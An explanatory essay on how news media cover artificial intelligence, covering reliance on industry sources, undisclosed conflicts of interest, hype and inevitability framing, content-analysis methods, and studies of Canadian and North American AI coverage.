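# AI in the News: Industry Sources, Undisclosed Interests and Claims of Inevitability

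## How news gets its experts and frames its stories

Few readers can test a new artificial intelligence (AI) system for themselves, so they rely on journalists, who in turn rely on people who know the system. Many of those people work for a vendor (a company that sells AI or whose value depends on its sale) or have money in one. Critics say journalists repeat vendors' accounts of their own technology, often without telling readers who stands to gain, and treat the spread of AI as inevitable. Others answer that reporters are already wary and that insiders know the most. Several terms in this dispute, such as framing and conflict of interest, have technical meanings that scholars developed while studying crime, war and medicine.

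### From announcement to article

An invented but ordinary case shows how a story gets its sources. A company has built a program that reads chest X-rays and will start selling it on a Thursday morning. On Monday its press office offers a dozen reporters early material under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. The material includes a press release, a summary of the company's own tests and an offer of a twenty-minute call with the head of research. One reporter accepts. The launch gives her a news peg, the event that justifies running the story that week. Her competitors can publish at the same hour, so she would lose the story by waiting. On Wednesday afternoon she calls a university radiologist for an outside comment. He has had the summary for an hour, thinks the results are promising and would like to see other hospitals repeat them. Her article opens with the company's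 figures and doesn't mention his caution until the ninth paragraph. She does not call the hospital staff who would use the program, or anyone who would rather hire more radiologists, because she has little time left and nobody has suggested it.

The company made one version of the story much easier to write than any other, though nobody lied and no money changed hands. Oscar Gandy, a communication scholar, called such help an information subsidy. *A Compromised Fourth Estate?* (Lewis, Williams and Franklin, 2008) quotes his description of efforts to "increase the consumption of persuasive messages by reducing their costs". Gandy's *Beyond Agenda Setting* (1982) covered bureaucrats, politicians and consumer advocates as well as corporations. A charity that sends reporters a study of AI's dangers and offers someone to interview is also providing an information subsidy.

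It is hard to establish how much news comes from public relations material, because good public relations work leaves few traces. Lewis and colleagues took 2,207 domestic news items from five British national newspapers and 402 broadcast items, all from two weeks of 2006, and searched for the press releases and agency reports behind them. Nearly one in five newspaper stories and 17 per cent of broadcast items came wholly or mainly from public relations material. One article on a hay fever vaccine reproduced the drug company's press release without adding anything. These figures are probably too low, because the researchers counted only what they could verify.

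*Information Subsidy and Agenda-Building in Local Television News*, an older American study, found that producers and editors at an Indianapolis station discarded more than three-quarters of the releases and similar material they received over four weeks in 1987. They kept material from business and government least often. The two results are compatible, because a newsroom can discard most of what arrives and still fill a fifth of its output with the rest. Neither study concerns AI, and both predate the present news business, so they show that supplied material gets into the news but not how much of today's news it makes up.

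### Whose account comes first

*Policing the Crisis*, by Stuart Hall and colleagues (1978), helps explain why a reporter who receives a company's version of a story feels able to lead with it. The book asks how British newspapers came to share the view that police and judges held of "mugging" in 1972 and 1973, and points to two routine pressures rather than a conspiracy between owners and the state. Deadlines push reporters towards events that institutions schedule in advance. The rule of impartiality pushes them to rest each statement on an "accredited" source: a member of parliament, an employers' or union leader, or an expert. These pressures give people in powerful institutions far more access to the news than others get, making them what Hall and colleagues called the "primary definers" of a topic.

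They have the advantage of speaking first. Critics usually get a hearing, but they have to start from the definition already in place. Hall and colleagues gave the example of race relations in Britain. Once the news had defined the subject as a problem of numbers, even liberals who showed that the immigration figures were exaggerated were still arguing about numbers. In the X-ray story, the company has made accuracy the subject. The radiologist can dispute it, but a reader who asks who pays when the program misses a tumour seems to be changing the subject.

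The theory leaves newspapers some freedom to choose among official statements and put them in their own words. It was also developed from crime and race reporting, where police and judges largely agreed, whereas AI vendors have rivals and regulators who may contradict them. Its account of experts does apply rather well to AI. Hall and colleagues noted that an expert's authority, unlike a politician's, comes from the supposedly disinterested pursuit of knowledge, but many AI experts are building the technology they comment on.

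In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States*, W. Lance Bennett (1990) proposed a narrower, testable hypothesis that journalists "index" the range of voices in the news to "the range of views expressed in mainstream government debate". He expected coverage to include a wider range of views when officials disagree than when they agree, whatever the public thinks. Bennett tested the idea on four years of *New York Times* coverage of US funding for the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. He also recalled pressing the NBC news anchor Tom Brokaw on why the networks had stopped covering El Salvador, and Brokaw asking in return what the media were supposed to do once Congress had fallen silent. Bennett thought that voices from outside the official range get into the news mostly through protest or lawbreaking, which puts them in a bad light.

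Bennett was writing about governments, not companies. Applied literally, his hypothesis predicts that AI coverage will include a wider range of views when legislators disagree about AI. The claim that journalists index AI news to the range of opinion among vendors is a different one and needs its own evidence. Bennett allowed that relying on official sources could be excused because voters chose them. Voters don't choose executives, so a defence of quoting them has to rest on what they know.

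### Conflict of interest

If the radiologist in the invented case held shares in a start-up with a similar program, he would have a conflict of interest by medicine's standard definition, whatever his honest opinion of the product. Dennis Thompson wrote that definition in 1993. As quoted in Spevick (2003), *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, it covers conditions in which a professional's judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or sound research, "tends to be unduly influenced" by a secondary one, such as money. The US Institute of Medicine revised the wording in 2009. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* gives its committee's version, which covers circumstances that create "a risk that professional judgment or actions" concerning a primary interest "will be unduly influenced" by a secondary one.

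Changing "tends to be" to "a risk" removes an ambiguity. A conflict exists whether or not the money sways anybody, so saying that someone has one is a judgement about the situation, not the person. The committee considered the usual retort, "judge my decision and not my finances", and rejected it because outsiders can seldom establish a motive, and the people who depend on a professional's judgement mostly cannot check it in time. Newspaper readers are in the same position. The definition also protects the source, because the radiologist's shares do not show that he is wrong or even biased.

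It is less clear how broadly to define a conflict of interest. Conflict-of-interest rules concentrate on money because outsiders can measure it, and the committee said explicitly that money need not corrupt more than ambition does. *Conflicts of Interest Between Systemic and Corruptive* (Peters, Kreutzer and Wormer, 2026) maps conflicts for science journalists along eight dimensions. Four are material, including ownership rights and industry marketing, and four are not, including beliefs, personal relationships and the wish for status. Under a definition this broad, almost everyone in an AI story has something to declare, including the executive, the researcher paid by a foundation worried about AI, and the newspaper that licenses its archive to a vendor or is suing one. A reporter who flagged all of it would tell readers very little, and Peters and colleagues warn against presenting research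 funding as corrupt in itself. A test based on financial ties is narrower, but a third party can check it.

How an article describes a source also matters, because readers know that a company spokesman represents the company but can't tell that a professor owns shares if the article mentions only the university. Peters and colleagues report that the Science Media Center Germany, which supplies journalists with expert comment, requires the experts it cites to declare their interests. A count of AI stories would show how often newspapers pass this information on to readers.

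### Frames, hype and inevitability

An article that declares every interest can still steer its readers by what it leaves out. Most later work uses the definition of framing that Entman (1993) gave in *Framing*. A writer frames a subject by making some parts of it more noticeable or memorable than the rest, to promote a particular definition of the problem, account of its cause, moral judgement or remedy. A story about the X-ray launch could focus on a shortage of radiologists and present software as the remedy. The same facts would also support a story about hospitals buying a product that nobody independent has tested, where the remedy would be a trial.

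Entman illustrates framing mainly with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. Of those told that 200 people "will be saved" for certain under one programme, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble with the same average result. Of those told that 400 "will die" under the same programme, only 22 per cent chose it. The effect is large, but each person saw only one description. Entman also cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced readers, who bring their own beliefs.

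Omission may matter as much as wording. Entman observed that before the 1991 war with Iraq, American news offered two remedies, war soon or sanctions with war likely later. It rarely presented negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait as an option, since no prominent politician was arguing for it. Bennett's hypothesis would predict this omission.

Inevitability framing is an omission of this kind. It presents the development or spread of AI as something that no public choice can prevent or redirect. Stories framed this way can still include advice on adapting to AI, but they leave out refusal, delay and a change of direction as remedies. A softer version, open-ended inevitability, presents AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain, as in the claim that AI will transform schools but nobody yet knows how.

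Hype differs from inevitability framing, although the two often appear together. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) require two conditions for hype: language that raises very high expectations, such as talk of revolutions and breakthroughs, and a rise in media attention. They note that other scholars also count extravagant fears as hype. Under either definition, hype concerns the size of the expected effect, while inevitability concerns whether anyone could decide otherwise. A columnist who calls the X-ray program the greatest advance in a century, provided that regulators approve it, is hyping it but leaving the choice open. If the columnist instead calls it mediocre, expects it to eliminate jobs and adds that hospitals will have to live with it, the column treats AI as unavoidable without hyping it. A forecast is not inevitability framing if the writer treats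 the outcome as something that decisions could change. This can be difficult to judge in practice because a short news item may not indicate whether the outcome could be changed.

### How researchers count

Researchers measure how common these practices are through content analysis, in which they code a sample of articles by fixed rules and count the results. Vicsek and colleagues took articles published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022, and kept the 208 that discussed AI in the title or first paragraph. Three graduate students coded these articles on 40 variables, including a benefit frame, a cost frame and the kinds of people cited. They followed a codebook, a written list of questions and permitted answers. The sample ends five months before the release of ChatGPT, so it includes no coverage since then. The coders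 also recorded benefits and costs the same way whether an article presented them as possible or certain, so the totals don't show how often articles presented AI's effects as inevitable.

A codebook is of little use if two people read it differently. Researchers therefore have several coders work through the same articles and calculate their agreement, often with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

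Alpha ranges from 0 for agreement no better than chance to 1 for perfect agreement. The correction for chance matters most when a code is rare. Suppose two coders check 100 articles for inevitability framing. They agree that it is present in 4 and absent from 86, and they differ over the other 10, with each coder finding it in 5 that the other rejects. They agree on 90 per cent of the articles, but two people who seldom answer "present" would agree on most articles by chance. The disagreement expected by chance is about 0.165 and the observed disagreement is 0.10, so alpha is only 0.39. Vicsek and colleagues report values generally above 0.80, the level that researchers commonly want.

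High agreement among coders shows that they applied the same rule, but the rule may still be poor. Entman complained that coders often add up positive and negative statements as if a headline and a remark in the last paragraph mattered equally. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, objects that some studies of technology news claim to have found frames but list topics instead. A story on the topic "AI and jobs", for example, might use the frame that AI will free workers from drudgery.

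The result of counting sources depends heavily on the unit counted, such as articles, people or quotes. In a hypothetical set of ten articles about AI, eight each quote one person from industry three times and one outsider once. The industry source is the same chief executive in five of the eight, a head of research in two and an investor in one. The other two articles each quote two outsiders, twice each, and nobody from industry. No outsider appears in more than one article.

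| What one counts | Industry | Total | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people | 3 | 15 | 20% |
| Appearances (one person in one article) | 8 | 20 | 40% |
| Quotations | 24 | 40 | 60% |
| Articles with at least one industry source | 8 | 10 | 80% |

All four percentages are correct. Industry sources appear in 80 per cent of the articles but make up a fifth of the people quoted, so a critic could report the first figure and a defender the second. The article count is the easiest to misread because its categories overlap, and 100 per cent of the articles in this sample quote an outsider.

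The result also depends on who counts as industry. Vicsek and colleagues recorded whether an article cited people directly invested in developing the AI product, including university researchers as well as business figures. Suppose that one outsider in each of the last two articles is a professor who is building the system discussed. If the coder counts both professors as industry, industry's share of the people rises from 20 to 33 per cent, and its share of the articles rises from 80 to 100 per cent.

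## The case that AI news follows the industry

The fullest versions of this argument start with newspapers' finances. A newspaper that loses advertising employs fewer reporters who know the technology. Those who remain have little time to test claims, so they depend on what companies supply and write about a product or a funding round because somebody has announced it. To explain it, they call the people who build AI and present them as experts rather than as people selling a product. The resulting news describes AI as a private matter between companies, investors and customers. Readers learn what they may soon be able to buy, but not that a legislature could restrict it or that their taxes helped to pay for it. *AI Hype in Journalism* (Dodds, Mine and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem partly to journalism's own norms, and people who hold this view rarely accuse reporters of taking orders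 from companies.

Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, accepted the middle part of this argument. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* (2024), he concluded that coverage "tends to be led by industry sources" and often takes their claims at face value. He relied on earlier research, including a British count in which nearly 60 per cent of articles were pegged to industry products, initiatives or announcements. He also cited a review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, which found mostly positive evaluations of AI and an economic framing. This is good evidence about what newspapers print, but it doesn't show that shrinking newsrooms are the reason. The most useful work on that question comes from Canada, where researchers asked journalists about it.

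### Canadian newsrooms, 2012 to 2021

Shaping AI is a research project with teams in Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The Canadian team collected 7,244 articles that mentioned AI between 2012 and 2021, from four newspapers and the magazine *Maclean's*. For *Entraîner l'actualité* (2023), Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues used software to count the names in these articles and group the articles by topic. The team also interviewed 14 journalists, in the summer of 2021 according to a thesis on the same interviews (Blottiere, 2023). The collection is rather noisy because the team left in articles where the French abbreviation for AI meant a financial group or, in video game reviews, computer-controlled characters.

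Canadian newspapers' revenue has fallen from 4.9 billion to 1.9 billion dollars since 2008, and the number of full-time journalists from 13,500 to 10,500. Google, Facebook and Amazon take 90 per cent of online advertising in the country, so some of the companies that technology reporters cover now collect advertising money that used to fund newspapers. The staffing figures cover all journalists, though, and the researchers did not count technology specialists separately, relying instead on recollections. One experienced journalist remembered *La Presse*, a Montreal newspaper, opening a technology section and closing it within months because it didn't attract advertisers. The paper moved the reporting into its economics pages.

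A freelancer described how low pay limits the choice of sources. A thousand-word column might take two days and earn 200 dollars. With an article due the next day, the freelancer would call a known contact who answers the phone and whose views are roughly predictable. An AI ethicist would get a call for an article about ethics, but not for one about a new app. This is direct testimony that haste narrows the range of sources, though it comes from very few people. It doesn't show that haste favours industry, since a rushed reporter would go back to any source who picks up. That conclusion also requires assuming that AI companies and laboratories are the ones with somebody available to answer.

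The name counts partly support that assumption. Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who helped develop deep learning (the technique behind most current AI), appears 491 times in 344 articles. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, another of its pioneers, appears 190 times in 117. Dandurand and colleagues found no critical AI researcher with more than 40 mentions, fewer than the Terminator's 79. Yves Gingras, a Montreal scholar of the history of science who thinks the media fell for the enthusiasm about AI, appears 8 times in 7 articles.

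These are mentions, not quotations, so an article that reports a prize for Bengio counts the same as one in which he explains AI. The 344 articles are also less than 5 per cent of the collection, so they show prominence among experts rather than a presence in most stories. Dandurand and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Bengio appeared in 93 per cent of *La Presse*'s articles on AI. That cannot be true of this collection, which includes about 2,200 articles from *La Presse* alone, so the earlier study presumably used a much narrower sample.

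Reporters went back to the same scientists for their expertise. One told the researchers that no one was better placed to talk about AI than the person who designs it. Another, a freelancer with a good grasp of the subject, said it was hard to stay critical in front of someone like Bengio, who knows far more and explains it well. Most of these scientists were university professors, and several were also invested sources. Bengio co-founded the start-up Element AI in 2016 and later advised ServiceNow, the American company that bought it. Hinton advised Google, and Joëlle Pineau divided her time between McGill University and Facebook's Montreal laboratory. All three held posts at CIFAR, a research institute that distributed federal grants to laboratories including their own.

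Dandurand and colleagues object that the authority these scientists earned in computing carried over to other subjects. In 2020 Bengio gave an interview to the *Montreal Gazette* about a Covid-19 app developed at Mila, the AI institute he directed. He talked about political leadership, public trust and the staff a tracing scheme would need. He was promoting his own institute's product, and a public health specialist would have known more about most of these subjects, though his opinions may still have been sensible.

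### What reporters knew and did not print

Being unable to check company claims may not fully explain why reporters repeat them. Local coverage of Element AI was favourable until the company was sold for very little in 2020, but one journalist said in the interviews that several reporters had known it had no working product, despite its public claims.

The other episode began when an editor assigned three journalists to find Quebec manufacturers that were using AI. They had heard companies describe AI's small miracles for two years, but they found almost nothing. One firm claimed to have a deep learning system ready to run its production line, then admitted during a reporter's visit that it wasn't ready. The reporter wrote the story but held it back in the hope that the system would start working, which it still hadn't done in 2021. The newspaper eventually published a version that left the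 failures to its last section.

Money doesn't explain this very well, because the newspaper had spent time on the subject and its reporters knew the promises were empty. According to Dandurand and colleagues, they held back the story because nobody in the newsroom thought a failure to deliver was news. The journalists said editors seldom dictate an angle, but one with more than twenty years' experience said colleagues are much alike and end up agreeing on what counts as a story. Another thought technology reporters covered new products glowingly about 90 per cent of the time, though some of the 14 journalists considered the coverage fairly balanced. If shared news judgement is the cause, hiring more specialists would not be enough, because people who choose to cover technology tend to like it.

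### From business news to missing politics

The section in which a newspaper prints AI stories is a rough guide to whether it treats AI as a commercial matter, though a story in the business pages can also be about layoffs or a new law. In the French-language part of the collection, 1,108 of 3,318 articles, or 33 per cent, ran in business and economics sections. The researchers' summary gives nearly 45 per cent, which doesn't match their own count, and they had no section data for the English-language titles. At *Le Devoir*, the business pages carried 22.5 per cent of AI articles and the technology and science pages 13.7 per cent. AI news was therefore common in business sections, but two-thirds of the French-language articles appeared elsewhere.

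The claim that such coverage obscures public action depends more on interpretation. Its best support is that the researchers found little coverage in Canadian newspapers of the more than 1.5 billion dollars the federal government had put into AI. This money meant that the industry was never purely private. None of the 14 journalists questioned the close ties between universities, companies and government. When the researchers asked what was *not* controversial about AI, the answers were that it is beneficial, especially in health care, that it is here to stay, and that it raises problems of ethics and privacy. Dandurand and colleagues think "ethics" became the accepted way to criticise AI partly because it suited organisations that preferred voluntary principles to legislation. Even João Magalhães, who disputes that journalists have systematically hyped AI, says in the University of Manchester's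 *Less hype, more drama* that they served large technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable.

It is difficult to tell whether newspapers influenced government policy or followed it. The project's second study, announced in *New Report* (McKelvey, 2024), found that Canadian AI governance concentrated on economic and industrial policy and that national investment dampened critical discussion. Newspapers may have helped to produce that policy. But Bennett's indexing hypothesis would predict the same coverage if reporters were following a government that had already decided to promote AI as an industry. In that case, reporters were following officials, and companies benefited because officials agreed with them.

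### A feature about grading software

In December 2019 *The New York Times* published a 1,500-word feature about Bakpax, a product that graded schoolwork. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan annotated it and found 19 problems. *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* describes the article as "sourced almost entirely from company spokespeople". Kapoor and Narayanan read more than 50 AI stories, including this one, from the *Times*, CNN, the *Financial Times*, TechCrunch and VentureBeat, and sorted the recurring faults into four groups in *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (2022).

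Four of the pitfalls are misleading comparisons with people. Writers describe software as acting on its own, illustrate articles with humanoid robots, compare programs to the brain, or compare a tool's score with a doctor's even though the tool does only a small part of the doctor's job. Six more involve exaggerated or false claims: hyperbole, loose comparisons with events such as the industrial revolution, forecasts without evidence, errors about what a tool does, errors about what a study found, and grand language for routine operations.

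Only two of the eighteen are about sources. A reporter may treat company spokespeople, or the researchers who built a tool, as neutral, or reuse the wording of public relations material. The last six are about limitations. An article may omit them, bury them at the end or attribute them to "skeptics" who supposedly can't see AI's potential. It may also ignore the human work behind a system, print an accuracy figure without saying how it was measured, or call the system an unknowable black box, which excuses its developers from explaining their choices.

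The checklist's examples for seven of these pitfalls come from the Bakpax feature. The table's last column lists people outside the company who could plausibly have helped.

| What the article told readers | What Kapoor and Narayanan found | Who could have added it |
|---|---|---|
| The auto-grader "teaches itself how to score" | It compared students' answers with correct answers that people had fed in | A teacher who had prepared assignments for it |
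| Bakpax can "read students' handwriting" and "auto-grade" work | The phrases came from the company's website | A school that had compared its grades with a teacher's |
| Studies show that machine-learning systems can outdo human tutors | The study cited never mentions machine learning | The study's author |
| The past seven years of machine learning brought the first real progress | The article gave no evidence, and products of this kind often fail | A researcher who follows educational technology |
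| There could be privacy concerns | The developer got to answer them | A lawyer who specialises in pupils' data |

The reporter could have corrected one claim without an outside expert by checking the cited study. A teacher or a lawyer could have changed the article's subject as well as its accuracy by asking who prepares the assignments and who keeps the children's work. Bakpax closed in May 2022. Kapoor and Narayanan call this "hardly a surprise" in an overhyped field, but start-ups close for many reasons, so the closure doesn't prove that the grading was poor.

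A better test of outside sources is a case in which reporters consulted them. Kapoor, Schellmann and Sen's *How to report better on artificial intelligence*, a guide for the *Columbia Journalism Review*, describes a *Dallas Morning News* investigation of Social Sentinel, a company that claimed its model could identify students at risk of harming themselves or others from their social media posts. Experts told the newspaper that nobody can reliably predict suicidal thoughts from a single post. The guide also has a good answer to the Canadian reporter who wanted to hear from the designers. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, recalled a story in which a vendor promised to revolutionise mental health care, and said the relevant experts were people who know how therapy works.

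The checklist shows that respected newspapers have published stories that rely on a vendor's claims. Another example is a *Financial Times* article about the exam software Sciolink, which quoted almost nobody except the software's creators. The checklist cannot show how common such stories are, because Kapoor and Narayanan gave no rule for choosing the articles and no count of each fault. Parts of the checklist are also out of date. For example, its first pitfall includes implying that AI may soon act without human supervision, but a reporter who implied that in 2022 was right.

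### Whether accuracy is the problem

*Deconstructing AI Hype* (2026) rejects the assumption behind a checklist of this kind, that hype does harm by misinforming people and so better-informed reporters and readers would be a remedy. Chowdhary, Zhang and Green, all at the University of Michigan, define AI hype as industry-led, speculative narratives that portray AI as transformative, inevitable and urgently necessary. They argue that hype matters because it helps to entrench AI, whether or not it describes the technology correctly. By entrenchment they mean that power and resources concentrate in the industry, AI spreads quickly across sectors, and the public has little democratic control over its direction.

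If they are right, technical literacy won't solve the problem. A parent might understand how an auto-grader works and still have no say in whether the school buys one. Chowdhary and colleagues therefore recommend what they call contestation, which means undermining the legitimacy of the people who promote AI and building enough collective power to pursue something else. Blix and Glimmer make a similar case in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*. They worry that critics who dismiss AI as a scam or a bubble misunderstand what is going on. The problem, according to the essay's subtitle in *Liberal Currents*, is "who and what it's useful for". A product that works can strengthen an employer or a government more than one that doesn't, so this argument still applies as the technology improves.

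Other critics of the industry still want to teach people about AI. *AI Literacy* (2026) agrees that technical competence is not enough, but proposes a political kind of literacy that would prepare people to help govern AI. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) accuses technology companies of benefiting from public confusion, and recommends technical literacy along with regulation and more democratic input. Morris (2026), in *VET*, treats exaggeration itself as the danger, and criticises narratives of "AI Denial" as well as "AI Hype".

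One objection to Green and his co-authors is that if accuracy doesn't matter, nothing separates hype from a correct forecast. In 2021, for example, *The New York Times* told readers that chatbots were clumsy but would "eventually become truly conversational". Kapoor and Narayanan listed this in their checklist as an unjustified claim about future progress, because the article offered no evidence. Two months after they published the checklist, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and chatbots soon became conversational. The forecast would have helped the industry in the same way had it been false. A reporter who judged it only by whom it helped would have had to leave out something true and important.

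Writers who try to define hype without reference to accuracy tend to rely on it anyway. Chowdhary and colleagues call the narratives "speculative", which is a judgement about evidence. Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, argues that the people who promote chatbots don't care whether their statements are true, so classifying those statements as true or false misses the phenomenon. But his definition of hype requires a promise to be "exaggerated and implausible", and nobody can recognise an exaggeration without some idea of what is true. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) quotes a more conventional definition, "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance", which avoids the problem because it is explicitly about accuracy.

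The better defence of the entrenchment argument is that some forecasts help make themselves true. If ministers believe that AI will spread through every sector, they may fund it, buy it and relax the rules that restrict it, and then it does spread. Dandurand and colleagues describe promises about AI working this way in Canada, attracting money and steering policy. The forecast turns out to be accurate, but it was still misleading if forecasters told people they had no choice. This applies more to forecasts of adoption than to forecasts of capability. Chatbots needed investment to become conversational, and a sceptical school board would not have prevented that, but it could have kept them out of its classrooms.

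Accuracy therefore still matters, but a reporter has to check more than whether a prediction will come true. The *Times*'s forecast about chatbots lacked support when the paper printed it but turned out to be right. A forecast that most hospitals will use AI could have excellent support and still hide the fact that hospitals decide what to buy. Whether people could have decided otherwise is also a factual question, but it is much harder to answer than whether an auto-grader teaches itself.

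If the test includes accuracy, readers can apply it to critics too. *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate* (Widder and Hicks) criticised media outlets for promoting claims that generative AI was inevitable, and its title announced that the hype was in decline. *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* (Hendrix, 2026) still described trillions of dollars of investment in AI. Someone who judges statements only by whether they strengthen the industry has no grounds for calling the first title premature. Challenging promoters also depends on accuracy, since one of the surest ways to undermine their legitimacy is to show that their earlier promises were false, as the Quebec reporters could have done.

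In *Should you believe the AI hype?* (London School of Economics, 2026), the academics Cristóbal Garibay-Petersen, Marta Lorimer and Bayar Menzat combine the two positions. They argue that public discussion has gone beyond what AI's technical specifications warrant, and that this limits the space for democratic control. On that account, inaccuracy is one way the industry becomes entrenched. An accurate article about Bakpax would have given a school board a better idea of the product, although the board would still have needed the power to refuse it.

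## The case that AI news is already sceptical and insiders are fair sources

Journalists accused of repeating the industry's claims can point out that much AI coverage, at least in North America, is already cautious or negative. They can also argue that the people who know most about new AI systems work for the companies that build them, so a reporter who avoids sources with a stake in AI will avoid informed ones too. These defences are independent and need different evidence. For the first, researchers have measured the tone of thousands of articles. For the second, the best available test of insiders' knowledge is whether their predictions came true.

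### Cautious stories in gloomy newspapers

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), the most recent large study of tone, analysed 8,924 articles about AI from twelve English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The articles date from January 2022 to September 2024, so they cover the arrival of ChatGPT but not the past two years. The 2,832 North American articles come from *The Wall Street Journal*, *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and Toronto's *Globe and Mail*. Piper and Pearman also took 4,000 articles that their search for "AI" had returned but that were mainly about something else, to see how the same outlets write about other subjects.

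Piper and Pearman used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in place of human coders. For each article, each model produced a one-sentence moral and a few keywords summarising it. For example, a story about a lawyer who filed court papers citing cases invented by a chatbot might have the moral that professionals should check a machine's work, and the keywords "caution" and "responsibility". Piper and Pearman counted thirteen keywords as cautionary, among them risk, ethics, privacy and trust. The models also rated each article positive, neutral or negative.

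The morals of North American stories featured greed, exploitation and bias more than those of other regions, and progress, prosperity and cooperation less. The share of stories with at least one cautionary keyword was 15.1 percentage points higher in North America than elsewhere. The study's estimates put 33.1 per cent of North American AI stories in the negative category, compared with 12.8 to 14.7 per cent in the other three regions. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the big North American newspapers simply pass on promotional material.

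But the same newspapers covered other subjects even more negatively. Among the comparison articles, 40.8 per cent of those from North America were negative, against 14.9 to 24.5 per cent elsewhere. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for sentiment, the gap in cautionary morals shrank from 15.1 points to 5.0. The remaining gap persisted when they left out each newspaper in turn. They conclude that the caution mostly reflects the general negativity of North American news, but that sentiment doesn't explain all of it.

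A defender of the press can still point out that one in three AI stories is negative, whatever the reason, and a critic can point out that the same papers cover AI less negatively than their average subject. But the comparison articles cover whatever else was in the news, including wars and crime, and it isn't obvious that a new technology should get equally bad press.

The adjustment is also hard to interpret because the published prompts asked the models how a story represented *AI*, not how negative it was in general. An article that criticises AI will tend both to be negative on that question and to have a cautionary moral, so adjusting for the answer would shrink the gap even if North American reporters had worries specific to AI. The study lists no other sentiment prompt, and this one makes little sense for the comparison articles, some of which came up in the search only because they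 mentioned Air India. General negativity remains a plausible explanation, but the drop from 15.1 to 5.0 is weak evidence for it. Piper and Pearman warn that this kind of analysis cannot establish a cause.

The study's list of cautionary words is also broad. A story reporting a company's promise of secure and trustworthy AI could be given the keywords "security" and "trust", and so count as cautionary. The two models applied the idea of a moral quite differently. For one version of the prompt, the study's published coefficients imply that Gemini found a cautionary keyword in about 65 per cent of North American AI stories and GPT-4o in about 48 per cent. The regional gap appears with both models, so the comparison between regions is more reliable than any single percentage. But one of the two Chinese outlets is *China Daily*, a state newspaper, and a paper can be more cautious than that without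 being very independent of the industry.

Averages also hide large differences between subjects. North American stories about AI were most negative when they involved politics, and fairly negative when they involved the media, entertainment or law. Stories involving health care, computer chips, retail or finance were more positive. Someone who reads mainly about hospitals or chip makers may therefore see little of the caution that the overall figures suggest. The more positive health care coverage is consistent with what Canadian journalists told Dandurand and colleagues, which was that AI's benefits in health care were uncontroversial.

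### How the tone changed

News coverage of AI used to be more positive. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) reviewed the earlier research in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* and found that most studies had reported positive framing overall. One study of *The New York Times* from 1956 to 2018, which also included three months of broader news, found no bias against AI. Studies disagreed about the trend. Nguyen and Hekman examined 3,098 articles from four British and American outlets over eleven years and found that the tone gradually became more negative during the 2010s, while another group found that discussion of AI became more optimistic after 2010. These studies used different outlets and different ways of scoring words, so their disagreement may reflect their methods as much as the news itself.

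Ryazanov and colleagues then collected articles that mentioned AI from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. The 5,846 articles came from 18 popular news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and *The Times of India*. They chose sites without paywalls because most of the public reads those, whereas earlier researchers had relied heavily on *The New York Times*. Monthly coverage rose more than sixfold after the launch, from 132 articles to 842.

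In their method, frame semantics, "frame" has a narrower meaning than in Entman's work. Software labels the kind of situation that a word evokes and the roles within it. In a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images, "warning" evokes the frame *Warning*, "artists" fills the role of speaker and the images are part of the topic. The researchers counted frames connected with danger, such as risk, crime and deception, before and after the launch.

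The share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Some of that increase could come from articles mentioning AI a third more often on average, which gave them more chances to include a danger. But danger frames also grew as a share of all frames, from 1.76 to 2.19 per cent, and *Warning* became three times as common. The researchers then checked by hand whether AI was the threat or the remedy, because a sentence about software that catches fraud also contains a danger word. In samples of 200 danger sentences from each period, one coder found AI to be the source of danger in 35 per cent before the launch and 64 per cent after it, and the other found 31 and 67.5 per cent. Much of the growth came from specific abuses such as exam cheating and email fraud, and much also came from unspecified threats.

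This is strong evidence of a change in tone, at least up to May 2023. It does not answer the complaint that AI news follows the industry, which is mainly about sources and agendas, because a reporter can write a frightening story about AI by interviewing a chief executive. In the same months, the frame for people in leadership positions grew from 0.6 to 1.1 per cent of all frames. That frame covers politicians as well as executives, so it can't show how much of the increase went to vendors, but Ryazanov and colleagues suspected that ChatGPT had worsened the industry's dominance of the debate.

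### Sceptical and out of date

Scepticism can also mislead readers. Vicsek and colleagues found that in the year to June 2022, three leading American newspapers wrote more often about AI falling short of past promises than about grand expectations, although most articles did neither. More than half of the articles mentioned technical shortcomings. *The New York Times* looked back at the failed ambitions of Watson, IBM's question-answering system. On 29 June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, *The Wall Street Journal* told readers that technology companies were pouring billions into AI but that the hype didn't always match reality.

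Little of this reporting was false. Watson had disappointed, and the chatbots of 2021 were unreliable. But readers could reasonably have drawn the wrong conclusion about what would come next. Vicsek and colleagues point out that articles about present limitations can imply that the future will be much the same, even without a forecast. A teacher who read in early 2022 that language software was erratic had no reason to expect that pupils would be using it for their essays a year later. The reporters had checked what AI could do, as the critics of hype recommend, but a reader who wanted to prepare for the next year needed to know how fast it was improving.

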